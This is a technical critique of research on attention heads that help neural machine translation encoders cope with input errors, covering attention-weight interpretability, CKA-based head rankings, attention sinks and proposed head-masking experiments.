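### Neighbouring words as a simpler explanation

A head that attends to adjacent words regardless of their type would produce much the same results. The word after an article is usually an adjective or a noun in English and a noun in French. The word before a noun is usually an adjective or a determiner. French nouns nearly always come with a determiner and English ones often do not, so such a head would also attend to determiners more in French. A preposition tends to come between a verb or noun and a determiner or noun, as in "voted on the report".

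Heads that attend to neighbouring tokens are common. Among BERT's 144 heads, Clark and colleagues found four that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next one, mostly in the earlier layers. Issam and colleagues found that their robustness heads also attend to the various parts of speech mainly in the early layers. They relate this to earlier work in which lower layers were better at identifying parts of speech, but the finding is also consistent with heads that attend to neighbours.

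Clark and colleagues allowed for position by comparing each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. One BERT head found the noun that a determiner belongs to in 94.3% of cases, compared with 51.7% for the best fixed distance, so it does more than attend to a neighbour. The best head for linking a preposition to the word it depends on was right in 66.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 61.8% from always picking the previous word. If translation encoders are similar, position might explain much of the preposition results and less of the article results.

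Issam and colleagues compare the robustness heads of the base, clean-finetuned and noise-finetuned versions with one another, but not with the remaining heads in the same layers, or with how often each part of speech occurs in the text or next to the noisy word. So it is not known whether robustness heads attend to adjectives any more than other heads do. They also do not report what the same heads attend to from the clean word in place of the noisy one. If a head attends from "a" to "apple" in the faulty sentence exactly as it attends from "an" to "apple" in the correct one, its attention is not a response to the error, though it may still help to repair it.

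The size of the weights is hard to judge for the same reason. For English–Spanish preposition errors, the robustness heads of the base NLLB model had a weight of 0.062 on verbs. In a 25-word sentence with four verbs, a head that spread its attention equally over all words would give each verb 0.04, and all four together 0.16. So 0.062 is more than an equal share if it is the average per verb, but far less if it is the total for all verbs. Issam and colleagues call it the average attention score of the part of speech, which could mean either.

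### Small shifts after fine-tuning

All three versions of a model distributed their attention over parts of speech in similar ways. In some cases, the noise-finetuned version put slightly more weight on the words that Issam and colleagues consider relevant. They give these examples, all for translation into Spanish and averaged over layers:

| Error | Model | Part of speech | Base | Noise-finetuned |
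|---|---|---|---|---|
| English article | NLLB | Nouns | 0.052 | 0.055 |
| English article | OPUS-MT | Proper nouns | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| English preposition | NLLB | Verbs | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| English preposition | OPUS-MT | Verbs | 0.062 | 0.069 |
| French article | NLLB | Nouns | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| French article | OPUS-MT | Nouns | 0.065 | 0.069 |
| French noun number | M2M100 | Determiners | 0.021 | 0.023 |
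| French noun number | M2M100 | Adjectives | 0.030 | 0.035 |

The weights rise by between 4% and 17%. Issam and colleagues report the same trend for other language directions, but add that it is sometimes unclear and that the base and noise-finetuned scores are sometimes very close. The examples are cases where the trend is visible, and they don't include repeated training runs, which would show how much the numbers vary by chance. The examples also compare the noise-finetuned models only with the base models, so some of the rise could come from further training on parliamentary speeches.

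Even a reliable rise would not show that any head had changed what it attends to. Issam and colleagues appear to identify the robustness heads separately in each version of a model, so the average could rise only because masking identified a different head after fine-tuning.

### Whether attention weights explain anything

Issam and colleagues base the part-of-speech analysis on the assumption that models, like people, attend to the parts of a sentence that matter for a prediction. Researchers have argued about this assumption since Jain and Wallace tested it in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), using recurrent networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

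Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting it was only about 0.3, where 1 would be full agreement. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that gave practically the same output. For one negative review, the network's own weights highlighted "waste". When Jain and Wallace substituted weights that highlighted "was", the network rated the review just as likely to be negative.

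Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but not the argument from substituted weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Even if other weights give the same output, the original ones can still be one explanation among several.

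Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the attention weights carry information that another network can use, by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. In recognising diabetes from hospital records, this simpler network reached an F1 of 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the original network's weights. It reached only 0.503 with weights from a network they had trained to attend to different words while making the same predictions. On a similar task for anaemia, however, these alternative weights worked as well as the originals. On two sets of news articles, the original network did almost as well when they forced it to attend equally to all words, so its performance there depended little on its attention weights.

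The dispute continues. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends input saliency methods instead, which were designed to measure how much each input word contributes to a prediction. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, says the dispute is unlikely to be resolved soon.

The dispute does not affect how the robustness heads were selected, because Issam and colleagues did that by masking heads, an intervention that doesn't depend on attention weights. It affects only the description of what the heads do, such as the claim that a head uses adjectives to repair an article. That claim relies on the weights and is more doubtful in later layers. In Jain and Wallace's tests, attention agreed much better with word importance in simple networks where each vector represents just one word. After the first layer of a transformer encoder, the vectors mix information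 from several words, so a head in layer 5 that attends to "important" may be collecting information that came from "report".

### Weights and the length of vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) make a more specific objection in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*: a high weight on a token has little effect if the token's value vector is short. They therefore measure the length of the token's contribution, ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the weight and f(x) is the value vector after the head's output matrix. For example, a weight of 0.3 on "the" with a vector of length 1 contributes 0.3, while a weight of 0.1 on "report" with a vector of length 4 contributes 0.4, even though the weight on "report" is only a third as large.

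Differences this large do occur in BERT, where the lengths of f(x) in one head ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that frequent words tend to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation with its attention weight was 0.06. Common words therefore contribute less in BERT mainly because their vectors are shorter, rather than because their attention weights are lower.

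If translation encoders do the same, the weights overstate how much determiners contribute and understate how much nouns and proper nouns do. The results for determiners would then be the least reliable in the part-of-speech analysis, including those for French noun-number errors, where the grammatical explanation is most convincing. In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues examined only the cross-attention, where lengths matched source words to target words more accurately than weights did.

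The original method of Voita and colleagues could show what a robustness head uses. One could stop the noisy word from attending to adjectives, otherwise leaving the head unchanged, and measure the distance between the representations of the noisy and clean words. If the distance hardly changes, the head does not need the adjectives, even if it attends to them strongly.

### Attention to the end of the sentence

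Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when nothing in the sentence is useful to it. Many heads put the surplus on a token that occurs in every input, called an attention sink. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token that marks the end of a text. From layer 5 onwards, changing these weights would barely affect BERT's output, and according to Kobayashi and colleagues, the vectors of the separator tokens contribute little.

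Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, report a similar pattern in the cross-attention of NLLB. When the 600-million-parameter model translated 1,000 English sentences into each of four African languages, 78–87% of the cross-attention went to special tokens, almost all of it to the one that marks the end of the source sentence. Words got 9–17%, and the tags that identify the language got 1.5–2%. (A later passage in the paper puts the language tags at 40–45%, which contradicts these measurements.) With German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi as target languages, words got 17–20%.

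These figures are for cross-attention, which belongs to the decoder and has its own weights, so they do not apply directly to the robustness heads in the encoder. Mutisya and Mugane did not measure the encoder's heads, and they leave M2M100 and mBART to future work. But NLLB's encoder receives the same end-of-sentence token in every input, and the results for BERT show that encoder heads can use such a token as a sink. A sink would also explain why the robustness heads attend to the parts of speech mostly in early layers, because the attention weight that words lose in later layers must go to other tokens.

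A change in attention to the end-of-sentence token could even account for the shifts after fine-tuning. Suppose that in the base model 60% of a head's attention goes to that token and 6.2% to verbs, so verbs get 15.5% of the remaining attention. If fine-tuning lowers the token's share to 57% and changes nothing else, verbs get 15.5% of the remaining 43%, or 6.7%. This would match the rise from 0.062 to 0.067 that Issam and colleagues report for NLLB, without any new preference for verbs. The 60% and 57% are invented, but the explanation would be simple to check. Mutisya and Mugane remove special tokens, language tags and punctuation from the cross-attention and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. The same could be done for the encoder's heads before comparing their attention to verbs.

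## Whether fine-tuned encoders rely more on these heads, and on fewer of them

Noise fine-tuning hardly changes which words the robustness heads attend to, so attention does not explain why the fine-tuned models cope so much better with errors. To look for another explanation, Issam and colleagues measured how often the robustness heads are also the influential heads, whose masking changes the noisy word the most. They call this measure "accuracy", but "agreement" is clearer because neither set of heads is a correct answer for the other to match.

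### More agreement after training on errors

Agreement was higher in the noise-finetuned models, especially in the deeper layers. Issam and colleagues found this for English–Spanish, the four other language directions and the Morpheus errors. They conclude that models trained on errors use their robustness heads more when updating the noisy word, and that this can explain why they are more robust.

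There is a good case for this conclusion. A head can change the noisy word a great deal without repairing it, so if the most influential heads are also the ones that pull the word towards its clean form, attention in that layer now mainly repairs the word. This would also explain the other results. After training on errors, the probes generally peaked no higher than before and the heads attended to the same kinds of words, so the models do not seem to have learned a new way of handling errors. They may just use an existing one more, which is plausible after at most 5,000 training steps. Agreement also rises most in the deep layers, where the probes get worse and the noisy and clean words have nearly the same representations.

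The paper does not specify what it counts when it reports agreement as a percentage. CKA gives each head one score for a whole test set, so for each type of error a layer has one top robustness head and one top influential head. That gives only one comparison per layer and error type, and a percentage needs more. The percentage could be the share of the top few heads that the two rankings have in common, or the share of sentence batches in which the top heads are the same.

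Comparing lists of four heads instead of single heads raises the agreement expected by chance. In a layer with 16 heads, two random picks are the same head 6% of the time, but two random lists of four overlap by 25% on average. In a layer with eight heads, the lists overlap by 50%. Computing CKA in batches would bring back its bias on small samples. Murphy and colleagues' approximation gives a CKA of 0.94 for two sets of 64 unrelated random vectors with 1,024 dimensions, which leaves little room for differences between heads.

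### Why the two scores converge

A more serious objection applies whatever the units are. The argument is original to this report, so the proof below gives every step.

Both scores for a head h use the noisy words with that head masked (W̃ₕ). The robustness score compares W̃ₕ with the clean words (W), and the influence score compares it with the noisy words with no head masked (W̃). Training on errors brings W and W̃ close together, so each head's two scores become nearly equal. The two rankings of heads will therefore tend to agree whether or not any head repairs errors.

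The proof uses angles because CKA distances (1 − CKA) do not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. CKA is a cosine, and Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that the corresponding angle, arccos(CKA), does obey it. For example, suppose three representations lie on an arc at 0°, 30° and 60°. The CKA distance from the first to the last is 1 − cos 60° = 0.5, but the two steps through the middle one add up to only 2 × (1 − cos 30°) = 0.27. With angles, both routes are 60°. A larger angle always means a larger CKA distance, so ranking heads by angle gives the same order as ranking them by CKA distance.

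Three angles matter:

- aₕ, between W̃ₕ and W̃, is the influence of head h.
- rₕ, between W̃ₕ and W, is its robustness score.
- d, between W̃ and W, is how far apart the noisy and clean words are with all heads working.

**Claim.** If the most influential head leads every other head by more than 2d, it also has the highest robustness score.

**Proof.** Let head 1 be the most influential, so that a₁ > aⱼ + 2d for every other head j.

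1. Going from W̃₁ to W̃ by way of W is no shorter than going directly, so a₁ ≤ r₁ + d, which means r₁ ≥ a₁ − d.
2. Going from W̃ⱼ to W by way of W̃ is no shorter than going directly, so rⱼ ≤ aⱼ + d.
3. By assumption, a₁ − d > aⱼ + d. Therefore r₁ ≥ a₁ − d > aⱼ + d ≥ rⱼ, and head 1 has the highest robustness score.

If two heads have influences of 20° and 15° and d is 2°, the lead of 5° exceeds 2d = 4°. The first head's robustness score is then at least 18° and the second's at most 17°, so the head with the greater influence must also have the higher robustness score. If d is 30°, the first head's score can be from 10° to 50° and the second's from 15° to 45°, so either could be higher. Agreement between the two rankings can therefore go from uncertain to guaranteed without any change in the heads, since their influences are the same in both cases.

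### What the score loses when d is small

The triangle inequality gives only limits. An exact formula shows what happens between them. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) treats the angle as the length of an arc on a sphere. W̃ₕ, W̃ and W are then the corners of a spherical triangle, and the law of cosines for such triangles gives

cos rₕ = cos aₕ cos d + sin aₕ sin d cos φₕ

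where φₕ is the angle at the corner W̃. It is 0° if masking the head moves the noisy words straight towards the clean ones, and 180° if masking moves them straight away, which is what one would expect of a head that had been pulling them closer. At 90°, masking moves them sideways.

Only the last term depends on the direction φₕ, so only it can distinguish a head that repairs errors from one that changes the word in some other way. This term includes the factor sin d, which falls from 0.5 when d is 30° to 0.035 when d is 2°, so the score becomes less sensitive to repair as the words converge.

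The following invented example gives directions to the two heads from above:

| Head | Influence | Direction φ | Robustness score at d = 30° | Robustness score at d = 2° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 90° (sideways) | 35.5° | 20.1° |
| 2 | 15° | 180° (straight away) | 45° | 17° |

Head 2, unlike head 1, pulls the noisy words towards the clean ones, so it should have the higher robustness score. At d = 30°, head 2 does have the highest robustness score, but head 1 is the most influential, so the robustness and influence rankings disagree. At d = 2°, head 1 is still the most influential, and the rankings agree more because the robustness score wrongly ranks head 1 first too.

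The distance d in a layer can also become small because of earlier layers. If the first six layers of a fine-tuned model have already turned the noisy word into something like the clean one, d is small from layer 7 onwards, and agreement there will tend to be high even if the later heads never deal with the error. This may be why agreement rises most in the deep layers. The falling probe scores, the shrinking distance and the rising agreement could all follow from the noisy and clean words becoming alike, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

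The proof doesn't show that agreement was inevitable in these models. Small CKA distances correspond to fairly large angles: a distance of 0.01 would look like zero on most plots, but it corresponds to 8.1°, so the most influential head would need a lead of more than 16° to guarantee agreement. Issam and colleagues do not report the leads. Still, agreement becomes more likely as d shrinks, well before it is guaranteed, so higher agreement alone is weak evidence that the encoder uses robustness heads more.

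Their plots could partly test this, since they show both the distance and the agreement for every layer. If convergence drives agreement, agreement should also rise with depth in the base models, where the distance mostly shrinks from layer to layer. The exception is preposition errors, for which agreement should fall in the deeper layers of the base models because the distance grows again there.

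### What could rescue the inference

Agreement is still informative where d is large compared with the differences in influence between heads. If noise fine-tuning raised agreement in a layer where the distance had barely changed, convergence could not have caused the rise, and the explanation of Issam and colleagues would be much more plausible. Four controls would help with the other layers.

The most direct test is to mask each head in both the clean and the noisy run, and measure how much the angle between the two sets of word representations grows. If masking the most influential heads in the noise-finetuned models also increased this angle the most, convergence would not explain it.

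Another control replaces the clean words with a decoy, made by adding random noise to the vectors of the noisy words until they are at the same angle d from the originals as the clean words are. The decoy is then the reference for a third ranking. Because the decoy has nothing to do with repair, its ranking's agreement with the influence ranking shows how much agreement closeness alone produces. Only agreement above that level would be evidence for the inference.

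Influence and robustness should also be computed on different sentences. Both scores use the same masked vectors W̃ₕ, so a head that happens to have an unusually large effect on some test sentences will score high on both. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of how language models integrate evidence, avoids a similar problem by selecting attention heads on held-out parts of the data, so that no trial is used for both selection and evaluation. For the translation models, one could compute influence on one half of the test set and robustness on the other.

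Finally, one could identify the robustness heads in the base model and track them through fine-tuning. If masking them in both runs showed that their effect on the distance had grown, that would be good evidence that the model had come to rely on them more.

### Stronger heads, fewer heads or new heads

Even with these controls, "relying more on robustness heads" would be ambiguous. According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuned models "rely more on" these heads, while according to its conclusion, they "use more" of them. Fine-tuning might increase the effects of the same heads (strengthening), shift a larger share of the repair to a few heads (concentration), or involve heads that did little before (recruitment). Recruitment tends to spread the repair over more heads, which works against concentration.

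A single number can measure concentration. Let eₕ be the repair effect of head h, for example the growth in the distance when one masks it in both runs, and let pₕ be its share of the total over all heads. The effective number of heads is

N = 1 / Σ pₕ²

If k heads contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, N equals k. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament by their share of seats.

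Here are four invented sets of effects for a layer with four heads:

| Case | Effects of heads 1 to 4 | Total | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | 2.9 |
| Strengthening | 8, 4, 2, 2 | 16 | 2.9 |
| Concentration | 7, 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Recruitment | 4, 2, 3, 3 | 12 | 3.8 |

In the first row, the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their squares add up to 0.344, so the effective number is 1/0.344, or about 2.9. Doubling every effect would double the total but leave the shares, and therefore the effective number, unchanged.

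Head 1 has the largest effect in every row, so if it is also the most influential head, the top heads agree in all four cases. Agreement therefore doesn't measure strengthening, concentration or recruitment. It could rise to 100% even in a model that spreads repair evenly over dozens of heads.

Measurement noise can inflate the effective number in a large encoder. If one of 192 heads has an effect of 10 and each of the others shows a spurious effect of 0.1, the effective number is 8.3, although only one head has a real effect. Heads that hinder repair have negative effects, which make the shares meaningless, so these effects are better added up separately. And because the effects are measured by masking one head at a time, two heads that do the same job could both count as zero.

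Issam and colleagues also report translation scores only for models with every head working, so they do not show how well the models translate with robustness heads masked. Their evidence about heads concerns the vector of a single word, and it is an open question whether the translation depends on what those heads do to that vector.

A fine-tuned translation model could have good vectors for noisy words and still owe part of its robustness to something else, such as the vectors of the surrounding words. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found a similar problem in language models. They trained models to report values from inside their own network, such as the activation of one neuron. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports correlated well with the true values. But when the researchers replaced a neuron's activation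 with a different value, the reports often did not change to match. For neurons in the late layers, away from the end of the text, the correlation with the new values was at chance level. The models had learned to predict the value from other information in the text and did not need the neuron itself.

### How to test for concentration

If a few heads do most of the repair, masking them together should bring back most of the damage from errors, while masking the same number of random heads should not. *Representations in Motion* (2026) found a similar concentration in a language model. It used patching, which replaces a head's output with its output from another run, to find which heads affect the model's answer. Most heads had little or no effect on their own. Patching just a handful of the top-ranked heads together recovered most of the effect, while patching the same number of random heads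 did almost nothing.

Other abilities are more spread out. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), masking heads one at a time suggested that many of them carry information from the image to the text. The study therefore estimated each head's contribution by masking many at once, 75% of them in the main experiments. Rankings made with more than half of the heads masked accounted for the model's behaviour equally well with fewer heads, probably because masking single heads misses how they interact.

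A similar experiment on translation models could go as follows:

1. Take the base, clean-finetuned and noise-finetuned versions of a model, and a test set with clean and noisy versions of each sentence.
2. On half of the sentences, estimate how much each head reduces the harm from errors, by masking heads on both clean and noisy input. The probability that the model gives to the reference translation is a more practical measure here than COMET, because it registers small effects and does not require a new translation for every head.
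3. On the remaining sentences, mask the top-ranked heads cumulatively (the top one, then the top two, three, five, eight and so on), translate both versions and record the COMET scores.
4. Repeat step 3 with random heads in place of the top-ranked ones.
5. Repeat everything for several fine-tuning runs with different random seeds.

Morpheus errors would suit this test better than article errors because training on them adds more robustness. For M2M100 on English–Spanish, training on article errors added less than one point of robustness compared with clean fine-tuning, which leaves little to divide among all the heads. With Morpheus errors, the gap between clean and noisy scores was 3.94 points after clean fine-tuning and 0.22 after noise fine-tuning, a gain of 3.72 points. If masking five heads in the noise-finetuned model raised its gap from 0.22 to 2.08, those five would account for half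 of that gain.

The scores on clean input are an essential control, because the results are interpretable only as long as the model still translates clean text well. With enough heads masked, the translations of both the clean sentence and the one with errors become nonsense, and the gap between their scores shrinks because there is no quality left to lose. The experiment should also replace a masked head's output with its average rather than zero, or at least compare the two methods. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), which masks heads that make language models repeat words from their context, includes a similar check that substituted activations from another run and found that the effect did not depend on setting outputs to zero.

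The random heads need to come from the same layers as the top-ranked ones, because some layers matter more than others. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) masked heads cumulatively in a fixed ranked order and compared the results with five random orderings, which matched the number of heads but not their layers. The entrainment study used random controls matched by number and others matched by layer. Masking either set did not have the effect of masking the selected heads, so masking that many heads, or heads in those layers, was not enough to produce it.

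Matching control heads by layer becomes difficult when the set being tested is large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined a group of 443 of a language model's 1,024 heads, which included more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers had too few other heads for a separate control group, so the control shared 222 heads with the examined group, and masking the control removed 90.5% of the effect under study. In a translation encoder with eight heads per layer, a separate control is impossible once the top-ranked set includes five heads from one layer. The test is therefore most reliable for small sets, which are also the ones that matter if repair is concentrated in a few heads.

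Several training runs are necessary because a head's role can vary between runs of the same analysis, let alone between fine-tuned models. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) scores heads by whether they help or hinder a language model on a task. It found that 84.0% of heads did one or the other with at least one random seed, but only a small fraction did so consistently across all seeds. If a different few heads mattered most after each fine-tuning run, repair could still be concentrated within each model, but NLLB and M2M100 would have no fixed set of robustness heads.

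Comparing concentration before and after fine-tuning also requires an estimate of how much repair the base model does in total, since a few heads could account for half of a small amount. One way to estimate this is to stop the noisy word from attending to any other position, in every layer, and do the same to the clean word in the correct sentence. The model then can't use context to repair the word's own vector, so the growth in the gap estimates how much that repair had reduced it. If masking five heads caused 20% of that growth in the base model and 60% in the noise-finetuned model, repair would have become more concentrated. Masking the base model's top five heads in the fine-tuned model would then show whether the same heads accounted for more of the repair or new ones had replaced them. Self-repair, where later layers make up for a masked head, would make both percentages too low,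 possibly by different amounts.

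## What happens to translation when specialised heads are removed or changed

Issam and colleagues judged heads by their effect on the vector of a single word. Other researchers have removed or altered heads and scored the resulting translations. Nearly all used source sentences without errors, so their results are only indirect evidence about robustness heads. The results do show how much one head can affect a translation, and how easy it is to misjudge that effect from an experiment.

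### Pruning an encoder down to ten heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, asked how many encoder heads a translation model needs and what those heads do. They trained standard transformers, with 48 encoder heads each, to translate English into Russian, German and French. To rank the heads they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the score of the model's next output token and divides it, layer by layer, among the parts of the network that contributed to it. In each layer a few heads ranked far above the others, and many of these had one of three recognisable roles:

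- Positional heads put their largest weight on the previous token, or on the next one, at least 90% of the time.
- Syntactic heads link words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object, at least 10% more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common relative position.
- One head in the first layer attends to the rarest tokens. In a model for film subtitles, it picked one of the two rarest tokens in 83% of the sentences that had a reasonably rare word.

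The positional heads were among the most important, which makes it more plausible that robustness heads also just attend to neighbouring words. Results for adjectives in one English–Russian model also support this: the best head for finding a noun's adjective was right in 74% of cases, compared with 72% for a rule based only on position. But for finding a verb's object, the best head was right in 78% of cases and the position rule in 41%.

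The rare-word head might matter for typos, because a misspelling often splits a word into unusual pieces that the head would attend to. It would probably ignore a wrong article or preposition, since those are among the most common tokens.

To find out whether the remaining heads were needed, Voita and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty:

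loss = translation loss + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates. Nearly all the gates ended up either fully open or fully closed, so the heads with closed gates could be removed. The decoder's weights stayed fixed to keep the decoder from taking over the removed heads' functions, but the encoder's weights kept changing.

The English–Russian model needed only 10 of its 48 encoder heads to stay within 0.15 BLEU of its original score. On subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. The heads with recognisable roles were the last to be removed, and a subtitle model with 17 heads left still had at least one head for every role.

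The encoder was still learning while the gates closed, and some functions moved to other heads. Positional heads, for instance, began to track syntax as well. The 38 removed heads were therefore not necessarily idle before pruning. Ten heads are enough for an encoder that has had time to reorganise, but we can infer little from this about how many heads the original encoder used.

### Removing heads without retraining

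In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from a trained English–French transformer without retraining it. They set the output of each of its 96 encoder heads to zero, one at a time, and measured BLEU on translations of a set of news articles. Removing a head changed the score significantly in only 8 cases, and in four of those the score rose. The largest drop was 0.53 points, from a score of 36.05.

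When many heads were removed at once, the model could lose about 20% of its encoder and decoder heads without noticeable harm, but quality fell sharply beyond that. With only 20% of the encoder's heads left and the decoder intact, BLEU was around 30, a loss of about 6 points. Voita and colleagues had kept a similar share of heads and lost 0.15 points. The two models differ in size and target language, and the researchers chose the heads in different ways, but retraining is probably the main reason for the gap. Many heads that seem useless when masked alone have functions that the rest of the network can only partly take over without further training.

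Michel and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which heads to remove. One used the effect of masking each head on its own. The other used gradients to estimate how sensitive the model's loss is to a small change in each head's contribution. The gradient method worked better, which is another reason for caution about the robustness heads, since Issam and colleagues found them by masking heads one at a time.

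In a smaller German–English model, the division between important and unimportant heads emerged during training. In the first two passes through the training data, removing heads lowered quality roughly in proportion to the number removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85–90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed. Fine-tuning on errors starts long after this point, when some heads already matter much more than others.

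### Dispensable on clean text

A head that is essential for translating sentences with errors can be dispensable on news text. Suppose a head repairs wrong articles, such as "a" in place of "an", and masking it costs the affected sentences 10 COMET points. The average score then falls by 10 points if every test sentence has a wrong article, but by only 0.1, too little to notice, if 1% of them do.

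Pruning with a penalty is likely to remove a head that repairs rare input errors. If closing the head's gate reduces the penalty by 0.01, and the head lowers the translation loss by 0.5 on 1% of the training sentences, its average benefit is only 0.005, so training will close the gate. The pruned model would then have the same BLEU score on clean text but be more fragile. More generally, *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) notes in its review of this literature that a head's effect can depend on the context.

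Michel and colleagues came closest to testing noisy text. They repeated their single-head experiment on MTNT, the set of Reddit posts, and compared each head's effect there with its effect on news. The two effects had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects on one set tended to have the same effect on the other. They took this to suggest that the most important heads are important everywhere.

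At a correlation of 0.5, the effects of removing heads on news translation would account for only a quarter of the variation in the effects on Reddit posts, which varied much more. Some of the remaining variation could come from heads that matter only for noisy text, which would be relevant to robustness. It could also come from chance, or from the change of topic and style, which can't be separated from the noise without a cleaned-up version of the posts. The Reddit dataset, MTNT, also has few misspellings.

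Translating clean and noisy versions of the same sentences with the full and pruned models would show whether pruning removes robustness in particular.

Reliance on a few heads comes partly from how a model is trained. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating the Inequality of Attention Heads for Neural Machine Translation*, attribute it to unbalanced training. Their method, HeadMask, switches off some heads during training, either random ones or important ones, so that the model has to use the others. Translation improved for several language pairs. Combining HeadMask with fine-tuning on inputs with errors would show whether a model can be just as robust when no small group of heads does most of the repair.

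### Forcing a head to attend to the right word

Masking a head removes everything it does. In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) studied pronouns by changing only how strongly a head attends from one word to another. In "I read the report. It was long", German needs "er" for "it", because "Bericht" (report) is masculine. The model has to find the noun that the pronoun refers to, its antecedent, which may be in an earlier sentence. Repairing a wrong article is similar, because the right output for one word depends on information that attention has to carry from another.

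The models were an English–German OPUS-MT model and the 600-million-parameter NLLB. Both belong to families in which Issam and colleagues identified robustness heads. Mąka and colleagues also trained versions that receive one or three preceding sentences as context. They tested the models on ContraPro, a set of 12,000 English–German examples, and a similar set of 14,000 for French. Each example has several translations that differ only in the pronoun. Contrastive accuracy is the share of examples in which the model gives the highest probability to the right translation. This measure is much more sensitive here than BLEU or COMET, because a single wrong pronoun hardly affects those scores.

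For each head, they measured the average attention weight from the pronoun to its antecedent and checked whether it was higher in the examples the model got right. They did this for the English pronoun in the encoder, where it attends to the English noun, and for the German or French pronoun in the decoder and the cross-attention. Then they set the weight to 0.01 or 0.99 and measured the accuracy again.

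To force a weight, they replaced the score that goes into the softmax. For a total weight of C on an antecedent of n tokens, the new score of each of those tokens is

log( C / (n(1 − C)) × sum of the exponentials of all other scores )

In the "a apple" example from the beginning, the scores were 0, 0, 1 and, for "apple", 2. The exponentials of the other three scores add up to 4.72. The score for "apple" has to rise to log(99 × 4.72) = 6.15 to give it a weight of 0.99, or fall to log(4.72 / 99) = −3.04 to give it a weight of 0.01. The other words split the remaining weight in the same proportions as before.

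Most heads paid little attention to any of these relations. In OPUS-MT, only one encoder head, in the last layer, attended strongly from the English pronoun to its antecedent. Forcing its weight down lowered the accuracy of all versions of the model, and forcing it up raised the accuracy of the version with three context sentences by 1.6 percentage points. A head in the last decoder layer, which links the German pronoun to the German antecedent, had a far larger effect. Forcing its weight down lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and forcing it up raised accuracy by more than 5.

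So a single head can strongly influence one kind of decision. The influential heads were mostly in the decoder, but this may not be true for errors in the source. Grammatical gender is visible in the German text, and the test gave the decoder a correct German context. For source errors, training only the encoder closed nearly the whole gap, so at least the repair added by training happens in the encoder.

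### Heads that attend without any effect

In NLLB, one encoder head in the last layer attended from English pronouns to their antecedents, but forcing its attention weight up or down had no effect on translation into German. For French, several encoder heads attended this way, and changing their weights had no effect either, though the model was already right about 92% of the time, which left less room for improvement. Other heads normally put almost no attention weight on the antecedent, yet accuracy rose when they were forced to attend to it.

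Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, found the same in four language models from the EuroLLM, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested the models on pronouns and other words whose translation depends on context. Forcing every head for every relation would have taken thousands of test runs per model, so they used gradients to compute how much a slight increase in each attention weight would favour the right word over the wrong ones. For most tests, they then forced only the most promising 3% of head-relation combinations. Some heads improved accuracy for several relations, languages and types of word, so even a head that responds strongly to one task may not be specific to it.

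In the smaller EuroLLM model, head 9 in layer 14 attends strongly from the German pronoun to the English one. Maka and colleagues set this attention weight to eleven values between 0.01 and 0.99, and accuracy did not change significantly above or below the usual weight. If the head had already been contributing as much as it could, accuracy should have fallen at lower weights and levelled off at higher ones.

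They hypothesise that the head is redundant because the model can manage with others that attend to the same relation, such as head 9 in layer 15. Forcing down the weights of both heads together would test this.

In 2024, Mąka and colleagues gave a different explanation for such heads, that they are important for some task other than choosing pronouns. This seems at least as likely for the EuroLLM head. All the candidate translations in ContraPro have a pronoun in the same place. A head that connects the German pronoun to the English "it" may indicate which source word to translate next, and the test cannot detect that because every candidate translates "it".

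The 2024 study also reported limited redundancy between heads. It forced pairs of helpful heads to attend to the right word at the same time, and compared the joint gain with the sum of the separate gains. For example, if one head adds 5 points, another adds 3 and both together add 6.8, the overlap is (8 − 6.8) / 8, or 15%. Most overlaps were below 20% for German and between 15% and 26% for French. This is compatible with the later hypothesis, because two heads can each add to the gain when boosted and still compensate for each other when one fails.

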